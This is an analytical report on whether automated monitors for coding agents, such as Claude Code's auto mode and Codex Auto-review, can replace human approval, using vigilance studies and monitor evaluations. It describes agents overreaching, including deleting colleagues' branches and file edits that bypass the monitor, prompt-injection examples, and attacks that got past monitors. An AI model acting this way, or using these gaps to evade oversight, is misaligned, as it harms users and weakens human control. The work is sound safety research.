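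Rarity also makes people miss things, even when they are not tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the same effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people decide faster that nothing is there, after looking at fewer objects. Harmful actions may well be rarer among an agent's requests than tools were among these images.

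The remaining cause is over-reliance on a system that is usually right. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people steered and managed fuel in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They were supposed to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. When the gauges were their only task, they caught nearly all of them. A programmer who does other work while a dependable agent runs is in much the same position as the participants who caught about a third.

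Expertise is a weak defence against over-reliance on automation. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the aid.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes an Anthropic trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend extending or ending it. The analysis involved four decisions, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost, and both options were defensible each time. A coin flip secretly determined which option the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken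 a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the effect.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) uses the trial to ask whether experts still make the decisions that matter. The experts were taking advice rather than answering permission requests, and following the agent was not a mistake because both options were defensible. The agent's help also improved the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with it and 55% of those done without it. But the experts often gave no sign of the agent's influence, which is worrying for approval steps. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.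 A record of an expert's approval is therefore weak evidence that the expert judged independently.

In hospitals, several of these causes probably act together. Prescribing software can warn a doctor of an allergy or a dangerous drug combination, and the doctor can override the warning. In their review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many overrides are correct, because the doctor already knows of the interaction or it does not matter for that patient, so override rates have the same limits as approval rates.

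In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, compares people who approve agent actions to hospital nurses. New nurses respond to every alarm, he says, but weeks of false alarms wear down their discipline until they miss a real emergency. He expects approvers to decline in the same way, and quickly. This is an experienced engineer's opinion rather than a measurement. Still, it may be even harder to stay attentive to permission prompts than to alarms, because an alarm goes off when something looks wrong, whereas many permission prompts appear for every action of a certain type.

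### Lost sensitivity or a shifted criterion

In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one such command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked faster. Even if the same decline happens within one person, interpreting it requires knowing whether how often people blocked harmless commands also changed, and Anthropic did not publish that rate for the testers.

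In ordinary use, Claude Code's users refuse 3% of requests. If harmful requests are rare, nearly all of those refusals are false alarms, so we can use 3% as the early false-alarm rate. The early sensitivity is then d′ = z(0.17) − z(0.03) = −0.95 + 1.88 = 0.93. The table shows three ways the hit rate could have fallen to 5%.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 |
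| Late, if sensitivity fell | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |
| Late, if only the criterion shifted | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |
| Late, if the person reads fewer requests | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 |

If false alarms stay at 3%, the person has almost stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones and refuses nearly at random. If false alarms fall to about 0.5%, the person can tell the two apart as well as before and has only become more reluctant to refuse.

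The last row describes someone who reads a few requests properly and approves the rest unread. If they read one request in five, and stop 85% of the harmful requests they read and 15% of the harmless ones, they stop 17% of all harmful requests and 3% of all harmless ones. If they later read only one in 17, these overall rates fall to 5% and 0.9%. The formula then gives a lower d′, even though they judge the requests they read exactly as well as before.

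A user whose sensitivity has fallen needs rest, better information or a replacement. If the user's criterion has shifted, making them more suspicious would restore the 17% hit rate but wouldn't make them a good reviewer. At a sensitivity (d′) of 0.93, a user who stops half of the harmful actions also stops about 18% of the harmless ones, and one who stops 80% of the harmful actions also stops about 47% of the harmless ones. The user who skips requests has more room to improve, because they would stop 85% of harmful actions if they read every request.

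Research suggests that when targets are rare, people require stronger evidence before reporting one. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for the same kind of target when it was rare and when it was common. People were much more reluctant to report a target when it was rare, with a standardised effect of 1.80 (researchers usually call 0.8 large), but rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the pooled effect may be too high. Few experiments used targets as rare as 1 in 100. The participants also knew that searching was their whole task, whereas someone who approves commands while writing an email may not be searching at all.

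Makers of coding agents could use their existing logs to investigate this by comparing how often users refuse ordinary requests early and late in a session. If refusals stay near 3% while the hit rate falls, that would indicate that users have lost sensitivity. A drop below 1% would suggest that users have shifted their criterion or stopped reading the requests. Response times could help distinguish these two explanations, because half a second is too short to read a long command. The comparison would have to account for agents proposing different kinds of action at different stages of a task.

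### What might restore attention

Sending people fewer requests reduces habituation and can make harmful requests more common among those that remain. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a filter passes 60 to the user, including 8 of the harmful ones. The share of harmful requests rises from 0.1% to 13%, but the user never sees the other two harmful actions.

That cost can outweigh the gain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt over a ten-task session. Under a policy that asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions that the policy let through without asking accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The rate of fatigue was an assumption, and changing it changed which policy did best. Users who write their own rules don't necessarily choose better.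 In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), such rules blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval did.

Another remedy is to plant test cases. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tell the screener immediately whether they caught one. The idea has some laboratory support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback increased the detection of rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms, as would happen if people had become more willing to report a target.

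Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer was associated with a larger shift towards missing rare targets, probably because nearly all of it confirms that nothing was there. Ordinary approvals may have the same effect, since nothing goes wrong after the user clicks "allow" and approving comes to seem safe. Planted requests could counteract this by making refusal the right answer more often. If 2% of requests were planted, a user who answers 200 a day would see four of them. An organisation with dedicated reviewers might accept that, but an individual programmer may see it as one more reason to turn the checks off. Even for professionals the benefit is uncertain, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

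Rotating reviewers is meant to counter the decline in vigilance. European Union rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least ten minutes away from them. Rotation can't help with misses caused by the rarity of problems, because the next reviewer sees them just as rarely. The benefit for vigilance isn't certain either. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a breast screening trial with about 1.2 million women, in which one of the two readers went through each batch in reverse order. This was meant to make the readers tired on different women's mammograms, but it did not increase the number of cancers found. With coding agents, a colleague who takes over the approvals also doesn't know what the user asked for.

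When users rely too much on an agent, it may need to present choices differently. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest having agents give the strongest arguments for both sides or ask for the user's view first. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, similarly proposes instructing the agent to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Asking for the user's view first may not be enough, because the analysts in the trial often abandoned a side they had already taken.

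### Whether the prompts are to blame

People may make poor approval decisions because the prompts are uninformative, in which case developers should improve the prompts before removing human approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Products reserve more informative formats, such as a preview of the changes, for file edits and whole plans.

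*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the action ran under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so even an attentive expert can't judge the request from the prompt alone.

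A better prompt would describe the action's effects. The programmer who asked for a branch clean-up could see that the command deletes 14 branches from the shared server, that colleagues created three of them, and that no backup exists. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect code changes line by line were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. They suggest that such a preview gives people something concrete to check, though careful people may both inspect code changes and review sensitive actions closely.

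Poorly worded prompts can lower the share of dangerous commands that people block at the start and speed up habituation, but the decline also depends on the number of prompts. Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, yet the testers blocked far fewer of them after many prompts than near the start. Longer explanations also take time to read, and in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

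The evidence for premise 1 is therefore strongest for people who approve long streams of mostly harmless raw commands. It is much weaker for someone who gets three requests a day, each with a plain account of what will change and whether it can be undone. The testers' 5% hit rate after 50 prompts is little evidence of how that person would perform, so it can't justify removing their approval step.

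## How automated monitors decide and how often they err

The second premise of the case for removing human approval is that a monitor judges the same actions better than people do. Claude Code and Codex both use a language model with written instructions as the monitor, but they send it different actions and give it different information. Those choices can affect the monitor's error rate as much as the model does.

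### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some actions to its monitor. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching the project, run without review, and so do actions that a narrow standing rule allows. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the monitor. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without review. Anthropic allows this because programmers can inspect these edits through version control, which records changes to a project.

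The monitor reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file changes beyond the project folder. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision without reasoning, leaning towards blocking. If an action passes this filter, it runs. If the filter flags it, the same model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Only the closing instruction differs between the two passes, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

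The monitor's instructions are to judge an action by what it would do, not by how the command looks. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the monitor should judge what the program would do. More than twenty default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. When an action matches a rule, the monitor checks a short list of exceptions and then whether the user authorised the action.

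In the branch clean-up, listing the branches skips the monitor, but the command to delete them from the server goes through these steps, and the monitor should block it. The agent then receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without trying to get around the block.

### What the monitor receives

Auto mode gives the monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions. It removes the agent's own explanations and the results that tools return.

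An agent trying to finish its task can produce persuasive reasons for a bad action, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved it earlier. Anthropic withholds these reasons from the monitor so that they can't lead it to a wrong decision. Anthropic also withholds tool results because they can contain prompt injections. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation". The monitor never reads that file, but it can still recognise that the user didn't ask to send passwords anywhere.

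The monitor loses some useful evidence this way. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the monitor can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

Anthropic compared monitors that were shown different information. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the monitor worse at catching overreach, possibly because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. A monitor shown only the actions missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

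The agent itself still reads tool results, so a separate detector scans them for injected instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. Auto mode also needs extra checks when the agent hands part of its work to a second agent, because a monitor could mistake the first agent's instructions for the user's request. The monitor reviews the assignment before the second agent starts and the work after it finishes.

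### The first published results

Anthropic tested both stages in March 2026, when the monitor ran on its model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The leaks were artificial attempts to send out private data, many of them disguised.

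The formulas for signal detection suggest that the reasoning stage improves the monitor's ability to tell overreach from acceptable actions, rather than just trading more misses for fewer false alarms. On overreach, d′, which measures this ability, rises from about 2.9 for the filter alone to 3.6 for both stages. If Anthropic had only raised the filter's threshold for flagging actions until its false alarms fell to 0.4%, the filter would have caught about 59% of the overreach, compared with the 83% that the two stages catch together. This estimate assumes bell curves of equal width, but the gap is large.

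The reasoning stage causes most of the misses. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions, and the two stages together missed 17%. This means the filter had flagged about six in ten of the missed actions before the reasoning stage let them through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user had written "clean up the PR", and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of a pull request. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

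Consent is harder to judge than danger because the command doesn't show whether the user agreed to it, and users often write their request before anyone knows which actions it will require. Leaks may be easier to catch because users rarely want to send passwords to a stranger, so the monitor can usually block the action without working out exactly what the user meant.

Anthropic considered an automated monitor with a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had been running agents with no checks, but called it "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action by hand.

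### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's monitor for Codex reviews an action only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this includes requests to run a command with wider permissions, reach a blocked network address, edit a file outside the permitted folders or open a new website.

The monitor is a Codex agent, and it receives more than Anthropic's monitor does. It reads the user's messages, the agent's updates to the user, and the relevant tool calls and their results. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. OpenAI withholds only the agent's hidden reasoning. This monitor could therefore check where "job abc123" came from, but injected text in a tool result can also reach it directly. Anthropic's comparison favoured withholding tool results, but it used Anthropic's model and instructions,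 so the same choice might not be best for Codex.

After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer way to proceed or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can override a refusal for one retry, but the monitor reviews the retry too and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action.

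Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative example of 10,000 actions, of which 720 are reviewed and 7 are refused. The refusals are about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions, so a refusal rate means little unless we know which total it is a percentage of.

The monitor approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved in March 2026. Some of the 0.9% it refused were probably correct refusals rather than false alarms, since people also approve harmful requests.

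In the tests on constructed cases, the monitor, running GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning, refused 90.3% of the overreach, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of prompt-injection cases when these were limited to attempts to run code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and tampering with data. They say the monitor allowed additional cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

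The monitor caught 96.1% of runs on the hard version of another test, MonitoringBench. Here Trębacz and colleagues counted a run as caught if the monitor would have refused any action in it. This is more lenient than requiring the monitor to stop each harmful action, because a refusal late in a run may come after some of the damage.

Human and automated attackers both misled Auto-review into approving commands, and OpenAI does not expect this kind of monitor to provide guarantees. The monitor also cannot stop damage inside the sandbox, because it never reviews actions taken there.

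### A test built from ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests whose general purpose is clear but whose limits are not. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four jobs: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files.

Each job has 32 prompts that vary in wording, target and setting. The wording ranges from an explicit command to a remark such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The target ranges from one named item to a broad group that includes things the user may not touch. The setting is either low-risk or high-risk, such as a live system. For each of the 128 prompts across all jobs, Ji and colleagues used the ticket, the owner and the setting to list the targets the user had authorised.

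Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran as the agent in isolated containers with mock command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus compared each action with the list of authorised targets, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

| Actions | Harmful, stopped | Harmful, missed | Harmless, stopped | Harmless, allowed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
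| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| 160 that the monitor reviewed | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that it did not review | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

The monitor stopped 30% of the harmful actions it reviewed and 32% of the harmless ones, so it could not tell the two apart (d′ was about zero). The false-alarm rate may be somewhat inflated, because 13 of the 22 false alarms came from service restarts, where the agent retried blocked commands one at a time. But the monitor did little better on branch deletions, where it stopped 5 of 22 harmful ones and 2 of 10 harmless ones.

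The monitor missed 94% of harmful actions when the prompt named a single target and 78% when it named the broadest group. Ji and colleagues suspect that the monitor treats large batches as risky without checking whether each item is authorised. It may flag a command that deletes ten branches but allow one that deletes a single branch belonging to a colleague. The mix of jobs explains part of the drop in the miss rate, which was smaller within each job. To check who owns a branch, the monitor would also need information from the server, most of which auto mode removes when it strips out tool results.

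In the high-risk settings, misses fell from 88% to 75%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 35%. The monitor refused more actions without getting better at distinguishing authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

Auto mode only slightly increased the share of tasks the same agent completed safely, from 29.7% without any checks to 32.8%, or about four more of the 128.

### Actions outside the monitor's view

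File edits made up 37% of the actions, and the monitor reviewed none of them. When the agent couldn't find the expected command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them. These edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses on that job, though the agent was not trying to evade the monitor.

The 37% depends partly on how Ji and colleagues built the test. In their containers, a file in the project folder represents the live system, so removing an entry from the file counts as deleting the item. Editing a local file would not normally delete anything from a real cloud service. But some teams keep files in the project that control live systems, and if another program applies changes to those files automatically, an edit can do as much damage as a command. Version control would still show what changed, though perhaps only after the damage.

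A coverage gap limits any monitor in a way that simple arithmetic makes clear:

share of harmful actions stopped = share that the monitor reviews × its hit rate on those

In AmPermBench, the monitor reviewed 64% of the harmful actions and stopped 30% of those, or 19% of all harmful actions. A perfect monitor with the same coverage would still have missed 36%. Catching the rest would require reviewing ordinary edits too, which would add delays and false alarms to the work agents do most often.

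### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

Ji and colleagues don't think their result refutes Anthropic's. The 81% miss rate includes 51 harmful edits that never reached the monitor. Without them, the miss rate is still 70%, so most of the difference must come from the actions and how the testers chose them.

Anthropic's 52 cases of overreach were ones that someone had noticed in real work, and people may notice blatant cases more often than subtle ones. Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, often with nearly identical names. Errors in their labels can't explain the gap, because reversing the six disputed judgements would lower the overall miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%.

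The miss rate in real use would depend on how often each kind of action occurs. If nine in ten harmful actions resembled Anthropic's cases and one in ten resembled the reviewed actions in AmPermBench, the monitor would miss about 22%. If the split were even, it would miss about 44%. Ji and colleagues ran each prompt only once, with one agent and simulated systems, so their results don't show the proportions in ordinary work. But they identify a type of request, common in running shared systems, for which the 17% figure is far too low.

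### Giving the monitor better evidence

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to look for weaknesses in the monitor. For two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more context, including whether a code repository was public and what state it was in, and by adding rules for handling sensitive data.

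Apollo repeated the test with attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on unseen attacks suggest that the monitor improved generally, not only on the examples Apollo had supplied. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent does unprompted. It also gives no false-alarm rate for this test, so the 7% alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from refusing more actions overall.

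The additional facts partly make up for the evidence that auto mode withholds. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work and sends the monitor the result. The monitor thus gets some information about the project that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

Anthropic also removed some decisions about consent by designing the new version never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even if the user asks. A user who wants to take one of these actions must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

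These changes did not stop every attack. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that an outside researcher got harmful code past the monitor in August 2026.

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether monitors can recognise explicitly stated authorisation. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the proposed operation stays the same but the permission changes. For example, a refund might be allowed while a manager's authorisation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. Each scenario has two permitted and two forbidden versions, so a monitor that always allows or always refuses is wrong half the time.

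They tested eight systems on 160 of these cases. The general model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS Safeguard judged every case correctly. Others allowed some forbidden operations and blocked some permitted ones. Qwen3Guard, which looks for unsafe content, was among the weakest and allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

Neither auto mode nor Auto-review was among the eight, so these scores don't apply to them. The scores do show that some models can follow permissions when given the policy, the request and the evidence. In AmPermBench, the monitor had to work out what "the stale jobs" covered without seeing a list of jobs and their owners. Missing evidence may therefore explain many of its errors, though the models and tasks also differed.

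Jing and colleagues also found that a monitor can appear effective because it is malfunctioning. In one run, a smaller Qwen model had to report its findings in a fixed format, and the system blocked any operation for which it could not read the answer. None of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but 58 were blocked only because the answer was unreadable, and just 10 of the 80 lawful operations went through. When Jing and colleagues forced the model to use the correct format, still no forbidden operation ran, but 71 lawful ones did. Claude Code also blocks an action when it can't read its monitor's answer, so a test of auto mode needs to count such failures separately from real refusals.

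Adding a second monitor can also block many lawful requests. On 1,215 further requests, based on public examples of access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one. Requiring GPT-OSS Safeguard to agree prevented that error but also blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

### Newer figures for auto mode

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with a newer monitor model, Claude Sonnet 5. Sharma and colleagues generated possible actions for 97 banking, messaging, travel and office tasks and recorded which ones each system would allow. If a task was to update a rent payment, for example, they also tried changing a different payment or checking the account balance. Most tests record only the actions an agent happens to propose, so a monitor can look safe because a well-behaved agent never proposes an action it should block.

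They weighted each unnecessary action by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user to 27 for an irreversible one that affects money or other people. By this weighted measure, auto mode allowed 30% of unnecessary actions, while four research systems using the same model allowed 8% to 11%.

Auto mode also refused fewer of the actions that a task entitled the agent to take, between 1.3% and 2.5%, compared with between 5% and 32% for the research systems. It lowered the agent's task completion rate by only 3.4 percentage points. Auto mode may therefore allow actions more readily without being worse at distinguishing authorized actions from unauthorized ones.

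An action can be unnecessary without being harmful, so the 30% is not a miss rate in AmPermBench's sense. Checking a balance during a rent update does no damage, and auto mode isn't meant to restrict an agent to necessary actions. The more worrying result is that the monitor would have allowed the actions needed for 74 of 581 planted attacks. Such an attack would succeed only if the agent also followed the injected instruction despite the separate detector, which may help explain why none of 720 injection attempts succeeded in a test Anthropic commissioned.

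This test also showed how much the user's words affect the monitor's decisions. Sharma and colleagues got the agent to propose each action by putting an instruction in its background instructions. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action they tried. A user tricked into passing on harmful instructions, like the employee in Anthropic's internal exercise, may therefore get little protection from the monitor.

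Sharma and colleagues ran the test three times with identical input, and any two runs gave the same decision on about 95% of the actions. Whether an action ran therefore depended on chance in roughly one case in twenty. A single run can give a fairly good estimate of the monitor's average performance, but it can't show that the monitor will reliably stop a particular action.

### Workload, coverage and version

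A new version can change which actions count as errors. In March 2026, auto mode's default rules required the monitor to block direct pushes by an agent to a project's main branch. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, which describes the product in late 2026, lists such pushes among the actions auto mode normally allows. A test that counted blocking one as a hit in March would now have to count the same block as a false alarm.

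Other rules have become stricter. The monitor now blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if it can't determine which folder the command refers to. It also has a rule against changing deployment settings in ways that would later expose secrets. Edits to files in the project folder, except certain protected ones, still skip the monitor, so the main coverage gap reported in AmPermBench remains. In many sessions the review now runs on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic can change the monitor without the user installing anything.

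The monitor can also lose track of a user's instructions in long sessions. If a user writes "don't push", the monitor should block every push until the user lifts the ban. But it rereads the conversation at each check instead of storing the ban as a rule, so the ban is lost if the message is. This may happen when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. A test made up of short sessions would not reveal this error.

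A monitor's error rate therefore applies only to a particular workload, coverage rule and version, and a comparison with human approval has to match all three. The closest published result for the branch clean-up comes from a test of the April 2026 monitor on simulated projects, where auto mode stopped 5 of 22 harmful deletions. Before relying on the current monitor for such deletions, the programmer's team would need to test it on their own kinds of branches and requests, with every tool the agent could use to delete a branch.

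## Comparing human and automated approval on equal terms

The second premise of the case for removal holds only if a monitor does better than people would on the same actions. Published hit rates from different tests can't show this. Auto mode stopped 83% of the harmful actions in one test and 30% of the harmful actions it reviewed in another, so a person who stops 60% in a third test could be better or worse than auto mode.

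### What makes a comparison fair

Both approvers have to judge the same actions, with a realistic proportion of harmful ones. People who see a harmful action every few minutes will probably check more carefully than people who have just approved 200 harmless ones. A monitor that judges each action separately isn't affected by how often harmful ones appear, so a test with too many of them overstates how well people would do against the monitor in practice.

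The comparison also has to count false alarms for both human and automated approval. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. Part of this apparent skill was a readiness to stop, since they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected.

A test should give each approver the information it would have in practice. A programmer may remember that a colleague still uses a branch, while auto mode's monitor lacks that information and most of what the server returns. If the tester gives both the relevant facts, the test measures how well they reason, which may differ from how well they would do at work.

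The human side of the comparison should match how people work. Many Claude Code users have standing rules for shell commands, so a test in which someone approves every command doesn't represent them. The comparison should also measure harm, because a refusal achieves little if the agent gets the same result another way, and a wrong approval does little harm if the user can undo the action.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

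Anthropic published the largest direct comparison in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but did not know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

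Of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). The margin of error on the human figure is only about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. The testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions went on, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

The monitor probably didn't catch more than the testers just by blocking more readily, though Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for either, so this can't be ruled out. If the testers refused only 1 in 1,000 harmless commands, the signal detection formulas imply that a monitor no better than they were at recognising danger would have to block about 22% of harmless commands to catch 89% of dangerous ones. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, roughly as ordinary users do, it would have to block about two-thirds. A monitor that blocked so often would be unusable, and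 at the software company Gusto, an early adopter, only about 10% of auto-mode sessions included any blocks.

The choice of commands is a more serious limitation. The study inserted commands that were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the tester's work. Such commands mainly test whether people read the prompt at all, and they are easy cases for a monitor that compares actions with the user's request, though the monitor still let 116 through. Real overreach usually grows out of the task. Anthropic's March test on real cases had a miss rate of 17%, mostly because the monitor misjudged consent. The 89% is therefore weak evidence about requests whose danger depends on who owns a branch.

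The announcement also doesn't give the number of different commands. If there were only a few, the monitor's score is based on a few judgements repeated many times, and its margin of error is wider than one calculated from the number of testers.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. One who approved a deletion may have been careless, or may have reasoned correctly that nothing in the test environment mattered. People protecting their own databases might refuse more often. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than people at work. It is also unclear how closely they resembled Claude Code's users. They are described as "paid professional testers" in the announcement's text, but as "paid developers" in a chart caption transcribed by Willison.

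The 13.6% also depends on session length. Longer sessions would have lowered the average, and sessions with only a few prompts would have brought it closer to 17%. Most users probably encounter fewer than one dangerous command per session, so people in ordinary work could do even worse.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing and benefits when people let agents run for longer. The outside vendor recorded the answers, but the company still had influence over which commands to test and which results to publish. Willison, a software developer who follows agent security closely, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed to the 11% it missed and asked for more independent confirmation, particularly of the claims about prompt injection. In Willison's example, a software package includes an instruction to fetch some files before running its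 tests, and the tool that fetches them steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this and would rather keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of the agent's reach.

The experiment is strong evidence that the monitor beats people who click through a long series of raw commands when the danger is obvious to anyone who reads them. It doesn't show how the two compare on ambiguous requests, or when people see fewer and clearer prompts.

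### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison measured harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was rated 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a production database. The share in auto mode was 2.4%. Manual sessions also had a higher share at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

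Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 63 of 100,000 manual sessions and 63 of 100,000 auto-mode sessions involved serious harm, and the systems flagged all the harmful ones. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because longer sessions or blocked commands trigger more flags, the share would be 2.4%. Auto mode would then look much safer even though serious harm was equally common in both modes.

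Comparing only flagged sessions can also understate the benefit of auto mode. If the systems flagged only 500 auto-mode sessions, 2.4% of them would be 12 harmful sessions, compared with 63 under manual approval. Auto mode would then have cut serious harm by about 80%, rather than the roughly 60% implied by the published shares. Anthropic could narrow the uncertainty by publishing serious harm as a share of all sessions in each mode.

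Users' choices could also distort the gap, because auto mode was still optional at the time. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there do more damage. Manual sessions would then include more opportunities for serious harm, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Alternatively, people may have chosen auto mode for long, ambitious tasks that they meant to leave unattended. Those tasks would give the agent more chances to cause serious harm, so the comparison would understate the monitor's benefit.

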